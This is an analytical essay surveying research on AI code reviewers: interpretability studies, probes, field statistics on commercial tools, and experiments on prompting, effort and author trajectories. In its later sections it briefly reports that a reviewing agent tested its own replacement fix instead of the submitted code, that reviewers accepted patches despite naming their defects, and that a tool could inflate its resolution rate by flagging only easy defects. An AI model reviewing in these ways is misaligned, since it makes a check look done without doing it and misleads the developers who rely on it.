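Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map how the parts of a model work together to produce an answer. They replace some of the model's components with an approximation made of features that are easier to interpret, then use gradients to estimate which features influenced one another and the output. The resulting graph applies to one input and is only as reliable as the approximation.

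In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (May 2026) applied this method and several others to Gemma-2-2b, giving the model 236 vulnerable and 236 safe C and C++ functions. Their main claim is that the model mostly recognises safe patterns, such as a check on the size of an input, and calls code vulnerable when it finds none. They also say that detection uses only 16% of the model's capacity, but this figure is the share of traced features that were active for a single buffer overflow.

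The claim about safe patterns rests on a score for each attention head:

$$I_h = (\bar m_{TP} - \bar m_{TN}) + 0.5\,(\bar H_{TN} - \bar H_{TP})$$

*TP* stands for vulnerable functions that the model correctly flagged and *TN* for safe functions that it correctly cleared. $\bar m$ is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and $\bar H$ is its average entropy, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code. The five highest-ranked heads, which the researchers call "safety detectors", all had negative scores, from −0.41 to −0.49.

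Length alone could produce such scores. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, regardless of their content, its entropy is $\log n$, which is higher for longer functions. Such a head would score about −0.35 (using natural logarithms) if the vulnerable functions were twice as long as the safe ones, and −0.49 if they were 2.7 times as long.

The study's other measurements are some evidence that the vulnerable functions were longer. Those functions averaged at least 25,000 active values per layer, several times the number in safe functions. One hidden state in this model has only 2,304 values, so the counts are presumably totals over all the tokens, which grow with the length of the function. Repeating the ranking on functions of equal length would show whether the safety detectors remain.

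Al Atiiq and colleagues also removed parts of the model, a method called ablation, to see what it would still classify correctly. They tested it only on functions it had originally classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%.

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
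| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One "safety detector" head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The fall from 100% to 6% without layer 11 may reflect general damage to the model. If the damaged model still answered "vulnerable" or "safe" every time, it flagged 35% of the safe functions and 6% of the vulnerable ones, which is worse than guessing. Removing other layers and testing the model on a task unrelated to security would show whether layer 11 has a special role in finding flaws.

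The last row is evidence against the main claim. If the model labels code vulnerable when it detects no safe pattern, disabling a head that detects safe patterns should make it flag more safe code. Instead, the model still labelled nearly all the safe functions as safe and missed more than a third of the vulnerable ones.

The 20 neurons are better evidence of how the model detects flaws. The researchers chose them because they were more active on vulnerable code, and switching them off halved detection while hardly affecting safe functions. This suggests the model responds to signs of a flaw, although a comparison with 20 randomly chosen neurons would strengthen the case.

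The study also offers little evidence about why models miss defects, because it ranked the heads and ran the ablations on correct answers. The percentages in the table are consistent with 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions the model got right, it missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable ones. To explain the misses, researchers would need to examine the same heads on the vulnerable functions it missed. The theory predicts that the heads responded to something in those functions that looked safe, such as a size check on the wrong variable.

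### Separating defects the model doesn't represent from defects it doesn't report

A test that combines probes with written reviews could show where misses occur. The closest existing tool is the Bug Attention Probe by Stein and colleagues. They train a small attention layer on a model's hidden states to tell buggy functions from sound ones, without using the bugs' locations. They then score each line by adding up the layer's attention weights for it. The highest-scoring line contained the bug 35% of the time on average, compared with 18% when they asked GPT-4o for the line. But on code of 60 lines or more, every method was close to random, so a version for whole pull requests would have to be much better.

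The test could work as follows:

1. Collect pull requests with one known defect each, and make a copy of each with only that defect repaired. Include repairs that remove code as well as repairs that add it.
2. Train a probe on other projects to score each function in a change for defects.
3. Have the model review each change several times, with instructions to report everything it suspects, and check whether any review explains the defect.
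4. Compare the probe's score for the faulty function with its score for the same function in the repaired copy.

If the probe detects a defect that no review mentions, the model probably represented the defect but did not report it. If the reviews and the probe both miss it, the model may not have represented it at all, or the probe may be too weak to detect it.

The defects that the model did report help to measure the probe's weakness, because the model must have represented those in some form. Suppose there are 100 defects, of which the model reports 60. The probe detects 80% of the reported defects and 30% of the other 40, and it raises a false alarm on 10% of the repaired functions. The share of unreported defects that the model represented is then roughly

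$$\frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} \approx 0.29$$

or about 11 of the 40. This assumes that a represented defect is equally easy for the probe to detect whether or not the model reports it. If unreported defects leave fainter traces, the true number is higher.

The probe's position in the text also matters. In the earlier login example, if the model reads `sessions.py` before `admin.py`, the hidden states for the first file cannot contain anything about the second, because each token draws only on earlier ones. The probe would have to read from a point after both files, such as the end of a question that names the function. With an agent, researchers could run the probe after every step to see whether a sign of the defect appears when the agent opens `admin.py` and fades before it writes the report.

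A second probe could be trained to detect when the model's verdict is wrong. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether a program is correct and another to predict whether the model's verdict on it is correct. Both probes use the hidden state from which the model produces its verdict.

As a last step, researchers could strengthen the probe's direction in the hidden states for defects that seem represented but unreported, then rerun the review. If the model then explains the right defect, and an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have this effect, the model can use the information. Prompting for more findings might then recover some of these defects. Catching defects that the model never represented is more likely to require a stronger model, more of the relevant code, or a test that runs the program.

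## AI reviewers in everyday use

Outsiders can't inspect the models behind most commercial reviewers, but they can read the comments these tools post on public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents wrote 72% of 39,122 review comments on pull requests opened by coding agents in popular GitHub repositories. Such records show what a tool reported and how developers responded, but not what it checked without commenting.

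### What the comments are about

CodeRabbit puts a heading on most of its comments: "Potential issue" for a suspected bug, "Refactor suggestion" for working code that could be better organised, and "Nitpick" for minor style points. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses these headings to compare 35,248 CodeRabbit comments on code written by five coding agents.

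| Agent that wrote the code | Potential issue | Refactor suggestion | Nitpick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 49.0% | 10.5% | 12.9% |
| Devin | 43.9% | 9.7% | 11.6% |
| Claude Code | 42.0% | 35.0% | 7.8% |
| Cursor | 34.9% | 33.5% | 19.8% |
| OpenAI Codex | 29.9% | 29.2% | 20.5% |

Most of the remaining comments are logs of scripts that CodeRabbit ran, replies to users, or comments without a heading. Leaving these out widens the gap. Suspected bugs then make up about 68% of the comments on Copilot's code and 37% of those on Codex's.

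CodeRabbit may have responded to differences in the code, but the agents also worked on different projects and tasks. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not adjust for the size of the change or the programming language, and they draw no conclusion about code quality. Their statistical test also assumes that comments are independent, so a few busy projects could account for much of the difference.

The same data offer a rough check on whether AI reviewers are more lenient with code from their own product. Copilot posted an average of 2.35 comments on pull requests it had written and 1.49 on those by other agents. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own products' code, while Codex showed almost no difference. These averages show no sign of leniency, but a few pull requests with very many comments account for most of the gap, and comment counts don't measure how many defects the reviewers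 found.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* more finely sorts 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to. CodeRabbit reported missing or incorrect functionality in 43.3% of them, and 17.7% concerned input checks. Only 1.5% concerned timing problems between parts of a program that run at the same time, and just 13 comments concerned naming or layout. The share about functionality rose by roughly 0.7 percentage points a month between September 2023 and September 2025.

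These shares are not detection rates. CodeRabbit may comment little on timing because such defects are rare, or because it seldom recognises them.

### Which comments lead to changes

Developers accepted 36.4% of the CodeRabbit comments they replied to, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. Of the rejected comments, 58% were false alarms, repeated something already dealt with, or fell outside the purpose of the pull request. The other 42% were technically valid but unwanted. For example, CodeRabbit asked one developer to add error handling to a function, and the developer answered that a prototype didn't need it.

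CodeRabbit misunderstood the code directly under review in 43% of the false alarms, and the system's design or behaviour in another 43%. Only 10% came from not seeing code in other files. That figure doesn't measure how much other files matter, because a tool that ignores them will mostly miss the defects they would reveal rather than raise false alarms.

The acceptance rate is also uncertain, because developers replied to only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments on the code. They may have fixed many of the problems raised in the other comments without replying, or ignored those comments.

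*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by looking for later edits instead of replies. It studied AI reviewers that run as GitHub Actions, automated tasks that a project can add to its repository. For the four tools with enough data, developers addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments, compared with 60% of human reviewers' comments in the same projects. The tools used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

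The findings about which kinds of comments get a response may have stayed accurate for longer. Developers addressed 23.2% of valid AI comments that consisted mostly of code, but 4.2% of those with no code. They also addressed comments on particular lines more often than comments on a whole file. A ready-made correction is easier to apply, but the problems may also have been easier to fix, since a tool can most readily write a short correction when the fault is in one place.

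Sun and colleagues looked for edits only in the file that the comment was about. In the earlier login example, if a comment on `sessions.py` led the developer to correct `admin.py`, this method would count the comment as ignored. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) uses a narrower test, counting a suggestion as adopted only if a later commit changes the exact line it is attached to. Both methods tend to undercount successful warnings about non-local defects. They can also credit a comment when the developer changed the code for another reason, although Sun and colleagues reduced this risk by having a model compare each comment with the edit.

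### The resolution rate

Vendors often judge their tools by the resolution rate, the share of a tool's comments that developers act on before merging:

$$\text{resolution rate} = \frac{\text{comments acted on before merge}}{\text{comments posted}}$$

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and the AI reviewer Bugbot, has published the share of comments from Bugbot and five rivals that were addressed by the time the pull request was merged. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that a language model judged whether each comment had been addressed, using public pull requests.

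| Reviewer | Resolution rate | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.1% | 50,310 |
| Greptile | 63.5% | 11,419 |
| CodeRabbit | 49.0% | 33,487 |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.7% | 24,336 |
| Codex | 45.1% | 19,384 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 30.9% | 21,031 |

These figures come from a vendor, and the tools did not review the same pull requests. A tool whose customers routinely clear every comment would score well regardless of its quality.

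Zhao also treats the unresolved comments as false positives, but developers reject many valid comments. They may also open a ticket to fix a real problem later. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* counts this as acceptance, but it would probably count as a failure in a resolution rate. Conversely, a developer may act on an incorrect comment.

A tool can raise its resolution rate by reporting only obvious local defects. Suppose a team's pull requests contain 20 defects. Ten are obvious mistakes in the changed lines, such as a misspelt variable name, and ten resemble the login bug. Tool B reports only the ten obvious defects. Tool A reports those too, and also posts 15 comments about effects elsewhere in the program, of which six identify real defects and nine are false alarms. Developers fix every real defect reported and ignore the false alarms.

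| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 25 | 10 |
| Comments acted on | 16 | 10 |
| Resolution rate | 64% | 100% |
| Defects found, of 20 | 16 (80%) | 10 (50%) |

Tool B has a perfect resolution rate but misses half the defects. If each defect like the login bug would take up 100 hours, the four that Tool A misses would take up 400 hours and the ten that Tool B misses would take up 1,000. Tool B saves developers from reading nine false alarms, but that is probably not worth the extra 600 hours.

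The resolution rate doesn't measure these misses, because a defect that a tool never mentions isn't counted in either the top or the bottom of the fraction. If the pull requests contained another 50 defects that neither tool reported, the rates would still be 64% and 100%. Low recall doesn't always come with a high rate, either. Gemini Code Assist found few of the known bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and comes last in Cursor's table.

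Cursor says Bugbot's rate has risen from 52% in July 2025, even as Bugbot finds more bugs. This is some evidence that the rate didn't improve just because Bugbot was flagging less. The announcement doesn't break down the additional bugs by type or severity, so they could still be mostly obvious ones.

Bugbot now also learns from developers' responses, turning them into rules for later reviews. It uses downvotes on its comments, replies to them, and comments from human reviewers about problems it missed. Only the human reviewers' comments show what Bugbot missed, and only when a person noticed the problem. The downvotes and replies could teach Bugbot to stop giving a whole type of warning that developers find tiresome, including the occasional important one.

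### How AI comments affect human reviewers

People often read an AI reviewer's comments before reviewing the code themselves, although each could catch some of what the other missed if they reviewed it independently. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how seeing the AI's comments first affects people's reviews.

Twenty-nine developers did 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which researchers had planted 48 defects. They worked unaided in a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted defect but presented as AI output.

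| | Unaided | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded defects found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but did not find a larger share of the seeded defects. Two other developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The seeded defects averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and those that GPT-4 added averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review led developers to report more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones. Neither AI review saved time or made developers significantly more confident.

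The term "high-severity" can mislead here, because most of the seeded defects affected the code's maintainability, not its behavior. The experiment was also small. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that GPT-4's review left the odds of finding a seeded defect almost unchanged, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from their published standard error, runs from about half the odds to about double.

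Tufano and colleagues also conclude that the AI review led developers to focus on the places it flagged. GPT-4's review contained 42% of the seeded defects on average, and the developers who received it found few others. If they had searched as well as unaided reviewers, and the defects they found had been independent of those GPT-4 found, the combined total should have been about 71%. However, GPT-4 may have found mainly defects that people would have found anyway, in which case the total would have stayed near 50% even if the developers' attention had not narrowed.

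As a group, reviewers who started from GPT-4's review commented on 23% fewer distinct lines than unaided reviewers did, and their comments overlapped more. Adding a second human reviewer to catch what the first one missed would help less if both had started from the same AI comments.

Developers given the complete review still added an average of 5.6 issues of their own. Unaided reviewers reported about the same number of issues besides the seeded ones, assuming they found roughly two of the seeded defects, which averaged four. This agrees with the earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which seeing one comment did not significantly distract reviewers from other types of bug.

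Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has finished, but developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, in which developers generally preferred getting the AI's review at the start to asking it questions as they went. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

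### What people leave to AI review

Long-term use may also change what people look for. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large, unnamed multinational software company (three of the four authors work at Microsoft). Of those asked, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed.

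Several interviewees welcomed this, because AI review could deal with small faults and leave them free to consider the design. But developers also had less choice about it. Large pull requests had become more common for 60% of respondents and less common for 13%. Also, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often.

Leaving the details to AI is reasonable if AI catches them, but 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. That figure can't include misses that nobody noticed. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. The survey found strategies that developers considered helpful for most problems with AI review, but none for overreliance.

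Under this division of labour, the person and the AI can also both miss the same bug. The login bug is a one-line detail, so a person concentrating on design might leave it to the AI. But finding it requires knowing how two parts of the system depend on each other, which AI reviewers often fail to work out. The survey had no question about which kinds of defect people had stopped checking for, so it can't show how often this happens.

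Among respondents asked about their use of AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Tufano's experiment shows why these answers are weak evidence that AI helps reviewers find defects. Developers who started from GPT-4's review wrote longer reviews that reported more issues, which could easily feel like better reviewing, but they did not find a larger share of the seeded defects.

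### Defects that nobody noticed

Field data do not include a count of the defects that both the AI and the people missed, because these defects leave no comment, reply or edit in the pull request. A pull request with such a defect therefore looks the same as one with sound code.

Some of these defects surface later, and two of Newman's interviewees describe how AI can contribute to failures. One recalled an AI-written fix that solved its immediate problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realised only after merging it. It is unclear from the account whether an AI had also reviewed the change. Another interviewee said that AI reviewers sometimes make plausible comments that are wrong, and that people "change the code to do it that way and introduce problems". In that case the review causes the defect, and the comment could still be counted as a success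 in a resolution rate.

An incident report could trace a failure to AI review only if it recorded which tool reviewed the change, what the tool had access to, what it wrote, and whether a person relied on its review. Even a detailed report would not give the tool's miss rate, which also depends on how many similar defects it caught, or show whether a human reviewer would have done better. CRBugBench addresses part of this problem by tracing later bug reports back to the changes that caused them, but it runs new reviews of those old changes. Applying the same method to changes that an AI reviewer had passed in everyday use would show which defects got through, at least among those later found.

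## Experiments in directing an AI reviewer's scrutiny

Field records rarely show why an AI reviewer missed a defect. An experimenter can investigate by making the reviewer look harder at the code. If it then finds the defect, it was able to recognise it and probably hadn't checked the code well enough before. If it still misses the defect, it more likely lacked some ability or information.

Such a test can mislead in two ways. The instruction may contain a hint. Telling a reviewer to check what every caller of `find_session` does with an unknown token would probably expose the earlier login bug, but only someone who already suspected the bug would write that instruction. The instruction may also make the reviewer report more of everything, and so find more defects. For example, the self-reflection prompt that Pereira and colleagues used in CR-Bench includes the advice that reporting a potential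 bug is better than missing a real one. A fair test uses instructions written without knowledge of the bug and counts false alarms on sound code.

### Checking line by line

*If LLMs Would Just Look* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a model reviewing a long file to a student who knows all the answers but makes mistakes because the exam is long, and who would fix them if made to recheck every answer. The first model tested, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, identified the vulnerable line less than 5% of the time once a program exceeded 300 lines.

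Their system first gives the model the unmodified program, then gives it versions that direct it to particular lines by number. It measures how the model's attention weights change, and a separate classifier uses those changes to identify the vulnerable lines. The largest improvement in F1 over other prompting methods was 5.3-fold.

This is weak evidence that directing the model's attention is enough for it to find vulnerabilities. The classifier gives the answer, not the model, so the gain may come from what the classifier learned about vulnerable code. Sovrano and colleagues came closer to testing this directly by having models check long files piece by piece and give the answers themselves. Both recall and false alarms increased.

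### Checklists and roles for models

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested a list of defect types and a set of roles for reviewing design documents. A model planted nine defects in each of 47 public documents and made up a conversation in which a developer and an AI agreed on the design. Three defects were decisions agreed in the conversation but left out of the document. Three were errors visible in the document itself, such as a claim of ten events above a list of twelve. The other three contradicted the conversation, and hardly any reviewer could find them without reading it.

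All the reviewers in this table used Claude Opus:

| Reviewer | Omitted decisions found | Visible errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, general request | 62.9% | 84.4% |
| One reviewer, told which kinds of defect to look for | 62.4% | 88.4% |
| Five stages with different roles | 53.9% | 79.4% |
| One reviewer, told the kinds of defect and given the conversation | 94.8% | 87.5% |

Naming the kinds of defect made little difference. A five-stage review found fewer defects than a single reviewer and took five times as long. Its stages came from a Google plugin in which agents with different roles check whether the design is understandable, technically sound and ready to build.

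The plugin lost some findings when it combined its stages' output into one report. Counting everything the stages reported raises its recall across all nine defects from 44.9% to 52.0%, close to the single reviewer's 50.4%. But the longer lists were also credited more with finding defects that did not exist, so some of the rise may be spurious.

Giving the reviewer the conversation produced by far the largest gain. Without it, the single reviewer missed 43 of the 141 omitted decisions in all three of its runs, but the same model found those decisions 85% of the time when it had the conversation. It had missed most of them because it lacked information that an instruction to read more carefully could not have supplied. Real conversations would probably help less, because the ones in this experiment stated each decision clearly and never reversed it.

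Experiments on code give mixed results. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared a system of 18 agents, each covering one aspect of code quality, with a single agent whose prompt combined all 18 sets of instructions. The single agent did as well or better. However, both used GPT-4o mini, an old model, and the judges rated the quality of the comments, not the share of known defects found.

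*iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a tool that routes code to prompts specialised in particular security problems. Without these prompts, its performance fell to about the level achieved with a general instruction. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a much smaller test, in which a structured review found two of eight known defects and an unstructured review found none. That difference could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues found that complete security harnesses also had mixed effects on SecPRBench.

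The human results on reading methods therefore apply only partly to models. Farrag's list made little difference to a model, much as general checklists often did little for people reading code. But roles did not help the model, although they had helped people reading requirements, the human task most like Farrag's. One reason may be that a role lets a person concentrate on a few questions, while a model may be able to handle many at once.

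Another difference is that the NASA experiment compared teams of equal size, while Farrag mainly compared one combined report with one review. When Farrag pooled three ordinary reviews, they found 51 defects that the plugin's report missed, and the report found 11 that they missed. So the roles found some different defects, but not many.

Neither Farrag nor Li and colleagues ranked the material by risk, so their results provide little evidence about whether the benefits of usage-based reading extend to AI reviewers.

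### Repeated passes and a vote

Cursor's early version of Bugbot tried to find more bugs by reviewing each change several times. *Bug bot efficiency*, a post on Cursor's forum, quotes the company's description of the process:

1. Eight passes look for bugs in parallel, each reading the diff in a different random order.
2. The system groups similar findings.
3. It drops any bug that only one pass found.
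4. It merges each group into one description.
5. It removes unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings and documentation errors.
6. A validator model looks for false alarms among the rest.
7. The system removes bugs it has already posted in earlier runs.

Shuffling the files before each pass should reduce the effect of a bug's position. Suppose a pass finds a certain bug 2% of the time when the bug's file comes last, as it does in the original order, but 10% of the time on average over random orders. Eight passes in the original order would find the bug at least once 15% of the time, and eight shuffled passes would do so 57% of the time.

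The vote then removes much of this gain. If each pass independently finds a defect with probability $p$, the chances that at least one pass and at least two passes find it are

$$P(\ge 1) = 1-(1-p)^8, \qquad P(\ge 2) = 1-(1-p)^8-8p(1-p)^7$$

| Chance of finding the defect in one pass | Found at least once | Found at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 6% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% |
| 30% | 94% | 74% |
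| 50% | 99.6% | 96% |

For a defect that each pass finds 10% of the time, the vote discards two-thirds of the successes. It hardly affects defects that are easy to find. (Cursor calls the step "majority voting". If it required a true majority of five passes, the 10% defect would survive only 0.04% of the time.)

The vote filters out rare false alarms. One that arises in 2% of passes would appear at least once 15% of the time but at least twice only 1% of the time. But because the vote selects findings by how often they recur, a false alarm based on a common misreading survives, while a real but subtle defect often does not. Cursor could instead have sent findings made only once to the validator, which would have required more validation and probably produced more false alarms.

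Repeated passes also can't help with defects that a model misses every time. In Farrag's experiment, the single reviewer found 79 of the 141 omitted decisions in all three runs, 19 in one or two runs, and 43 in none. Pooling the runs raised recall on these defects only from 62% to 70%. More passes might have found some of the 43, because a defect that a reviewer has a 10% chance of finding in each run will be missed in all three 73% of the time.

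Cursor later replaced this process with an agent that decides for itself what to investigate. According to *Building a better Bugbot*, a forum summary of the company's account, this brought the biggest improvement. Cursor's earlier prompts had restrained the model, but the new ones encouraged it to look into anything suspicious. The agent gained tools at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the encouragement alone.

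### More effort with the same instructions

Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much work they do before answering. Changing this setting tests scrutiny more cleanly than changing the prompt, because a new prompt may also give the model a hint.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches at low, medium and high effort. Coding agents had written the patches to fix reported issues in Django, a Python web framework. All the patches passed a standard benchmark's tests, but most failed a stricter set. After checking the labels, the researchers counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Each reviewer had the issue report, the repository and tools to run code, but no internet access.

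| Model | Wrong patches accepted: low | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2, 7, 4 |

At high effort, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it had caught. It rejected no more correct patches than at low effort, so it had become better at telling wrong patches from correct ones, not just stricter. Lack of effort explains roughly a third of Opus's 37 wrong acceptances at low effort, and the rest mostly persisted at high effort.

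Some low-effort reviews involved almost no checking. Opus skipped its written reasoning, or "thinking", in 18 of the 90. In every model and setting where this happened, all the reviews without thinking passed the patch. But 12 of the 18 patches Opus passed this way were correct, so it seems to have skipped thinking more often when the patch was sound. The other six are only a small part of its 37 wrong acceptances.

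In many other cases, the reviewer noticed the defect and accepted the patch anyway. Across all models and settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of these reviews they named the defect that made the patch wrong. The prompt told reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. More scrutiny would not have helped these reviewers find the defect, but it might have changed how important they thought it was.

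The reviewers may also have been right to accept some of these patches. The stricter tests derive from the official fix and can require behaviour that the issue never mentions. A model compared the tests with the issues and rated the tested behaviour as clearly required by the issue for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and as not required for 32. No person checked these ratings. Of the 23 wrong patches that remain when those 32 are excluded, Opus accepted 57% at low effort and 35% at high effort. The gap is as large as before, but with so few patches it is no longer statistically significant. The improvement with effort may well be real, but the high acceptance rates probably overstate how many defects Opus missed.

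Opus also seemed to remember many of the official fixes from training. Given only the issue text, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that it could not have copied from that text. In reviews where a remembered fix seemed decisive, as judged by Opus 5.5 itself, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, instead of checking them against the issue. But the issues with well-remembered fixes may also have been harder to review.

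### Asking for explanations and fixes

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that asking reviewers to justify their verdicts mainly made them reject more correct code. Jin and Chen gave five models short Python functions, in correct and buggy versions, with a description of what each function should do. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest added a request for a fix if the answer was no.

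On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct functions when asked only for a verdict, and 73% under the fullest prompt. It accepted 2.4% of the buggy functions under the verdict-only prompt and none under the fullest. Models claimed a logic error in nearly half of all the mistaken rejections they explained, and invented a requirement in another 14%.

The fullest prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so in a model without hidden reasoning, such as GPT-4o, writing the explanation could not have caused the rejection. The request itself must have changed the verdict, perhaps because asking for a fix implies that something is wrong.

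A November 2026 replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, also by Farrag, found a much smaller effect with six newer models. The table shows the share of supposedly correct programs that reviewers rejected.

| Test | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Replication, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Replication, after checking labels with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
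| Replication, after further checks of disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Many of the rejections counted as mistakes were correct. The original software never ran the tests for one of the three problem sets, and 79 programs that passed Farrag's first check of the labels later turned out to have defects. The last row may be slightly too favourable to the models, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected.

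When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted just 1.0% of buggy programs, which left almost no room for improvement. They accepted 0.8% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. The richer prompt did produce usable reports. When the models rejected a buggy program, their explanations identified the planted defect 99.5% of the time and their fixes passed the tests 93% of the time. In SecPRBench, by contrast, most misses involved a finding that named the right file but the wrong mechanism. This suggests that explaining a defect is much easier in a short function with a written specification than in a large change.

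Farrag also let a coding agent run the programs. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. An agent that runs code during a review has therefore not always tested the code under review.

### Giving the reviewer the author's trajectory

A coding agent's trajectory records its plans, assumptions and failed tests. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether this record helps another agent review the code. They collected 339 changes by coding agents across 113 tasks. A model compared each change with a reference solution and commented on its problems, writing 882 comments in total. The researchers then measured how many of these a reviewer also raised. The reviewer was always GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the repository.

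With the diff and repository alone, the reviewer raised 23.0% of the problems on average. Adding the full trajectory increased this to 25.9%, but the reviewer read only about 10% of the trajectory's text. When it received only the trajectory's messages, without the commands and their output, it raised 29.0%.

The best method, at 30.4%, had the reviewer turn the trajectory into a list of questions before inspecting the code. For each question, the reviewer cited a step in the trajectory and named a place in the code, a case that might fail and a way to test it. On the 51 problems that explained why a change failed its task's tests, this method raised recall from 22.9% to 40.4%.

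In one task, an author's assumption led the reviewer to a bug. An agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into objects, and wrote that its new method would still use any custom conversion functions that developers had registered. The reviewer tested this claim by registering a function that always returned 999, but the new method ignored it and returned 1. Reviewers in CRBugBench had sometimes accepted an author's claim as fact without testing it.

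Part of the gain may have come from knowing what the code was meant to do, which could have exposed some of the problems by itself, as the conversation did in Farrag's experiment. The trajectory includes the user's original request, but the reviewer that worked from the diff had no separate description of the task. Testing a reviewer given both the diff and the request would separate the effect of the request from that of the rest of the trajectory.

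The list of questions seems to have shifted the reviewer's scrutiny as well as adding to it. In one set of reviews, the reviewer found 58 problems with the list that it had missed with the diff alone, but it also missed 28 that it had found with the diff alone. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs. If the rest come from the questions, a team could review each change both ways and combine the findings, though it would pay for two reviews.

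## Measuring scrutiny against risk

Recall gives every defect the same weight, so it can't show whether a reviewer finds the defects that would do the most harm. Showing this takes three numbers for each region of a change: the probability $p$ that the region holds a defect, the harm $c$ that the defect would do, and the rate $d$ at which the reviewer detects defects there. The expected harm that escapes review is then

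$$H = \sum_i p_i \, c_i \, (1 - d_i)$$

### Recall and escaped harm

Suppose a pull request edits an access check, adds a feature and changes some configuration. The table measures harm in hours of work.

| Region | Probability of a defect | Harm | Risk | Reviewer A detects | Reviewer B detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access check | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 | 40% | 80% |
| New feature | 0.30 | 5 | 1.5 | 80% | 40% |
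| Configuration | 0.10 | 20 | 2.0 | 50% | 50% |

Over many such changes, A would find 69% of the defects and B 47%, but A would let through 4.3 hours of harm per change and B 2.9. A's lead in recall comes from the new feature, which has two-thirds of the expected defects but less than a fifth of the risk.

Nobody knows these probabilities and harms exactly, but the comparison can hold even with rough estimates. If the other numbers stay the same, B lets less harm through as long as the harm from a defect in the access check would exceed 30 hours.

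The formula can also show where more scrutiny would help. A second look by B at the access check might raise detection there only from 80% to 82%, saving 0.1 hours. A second look at the new feature might raise detection from 40% to 60%, saving 0.3 hours. A reviewer that follows risk should therefore take its second look where it would prevent the most harm, which is not always the riskiest region.

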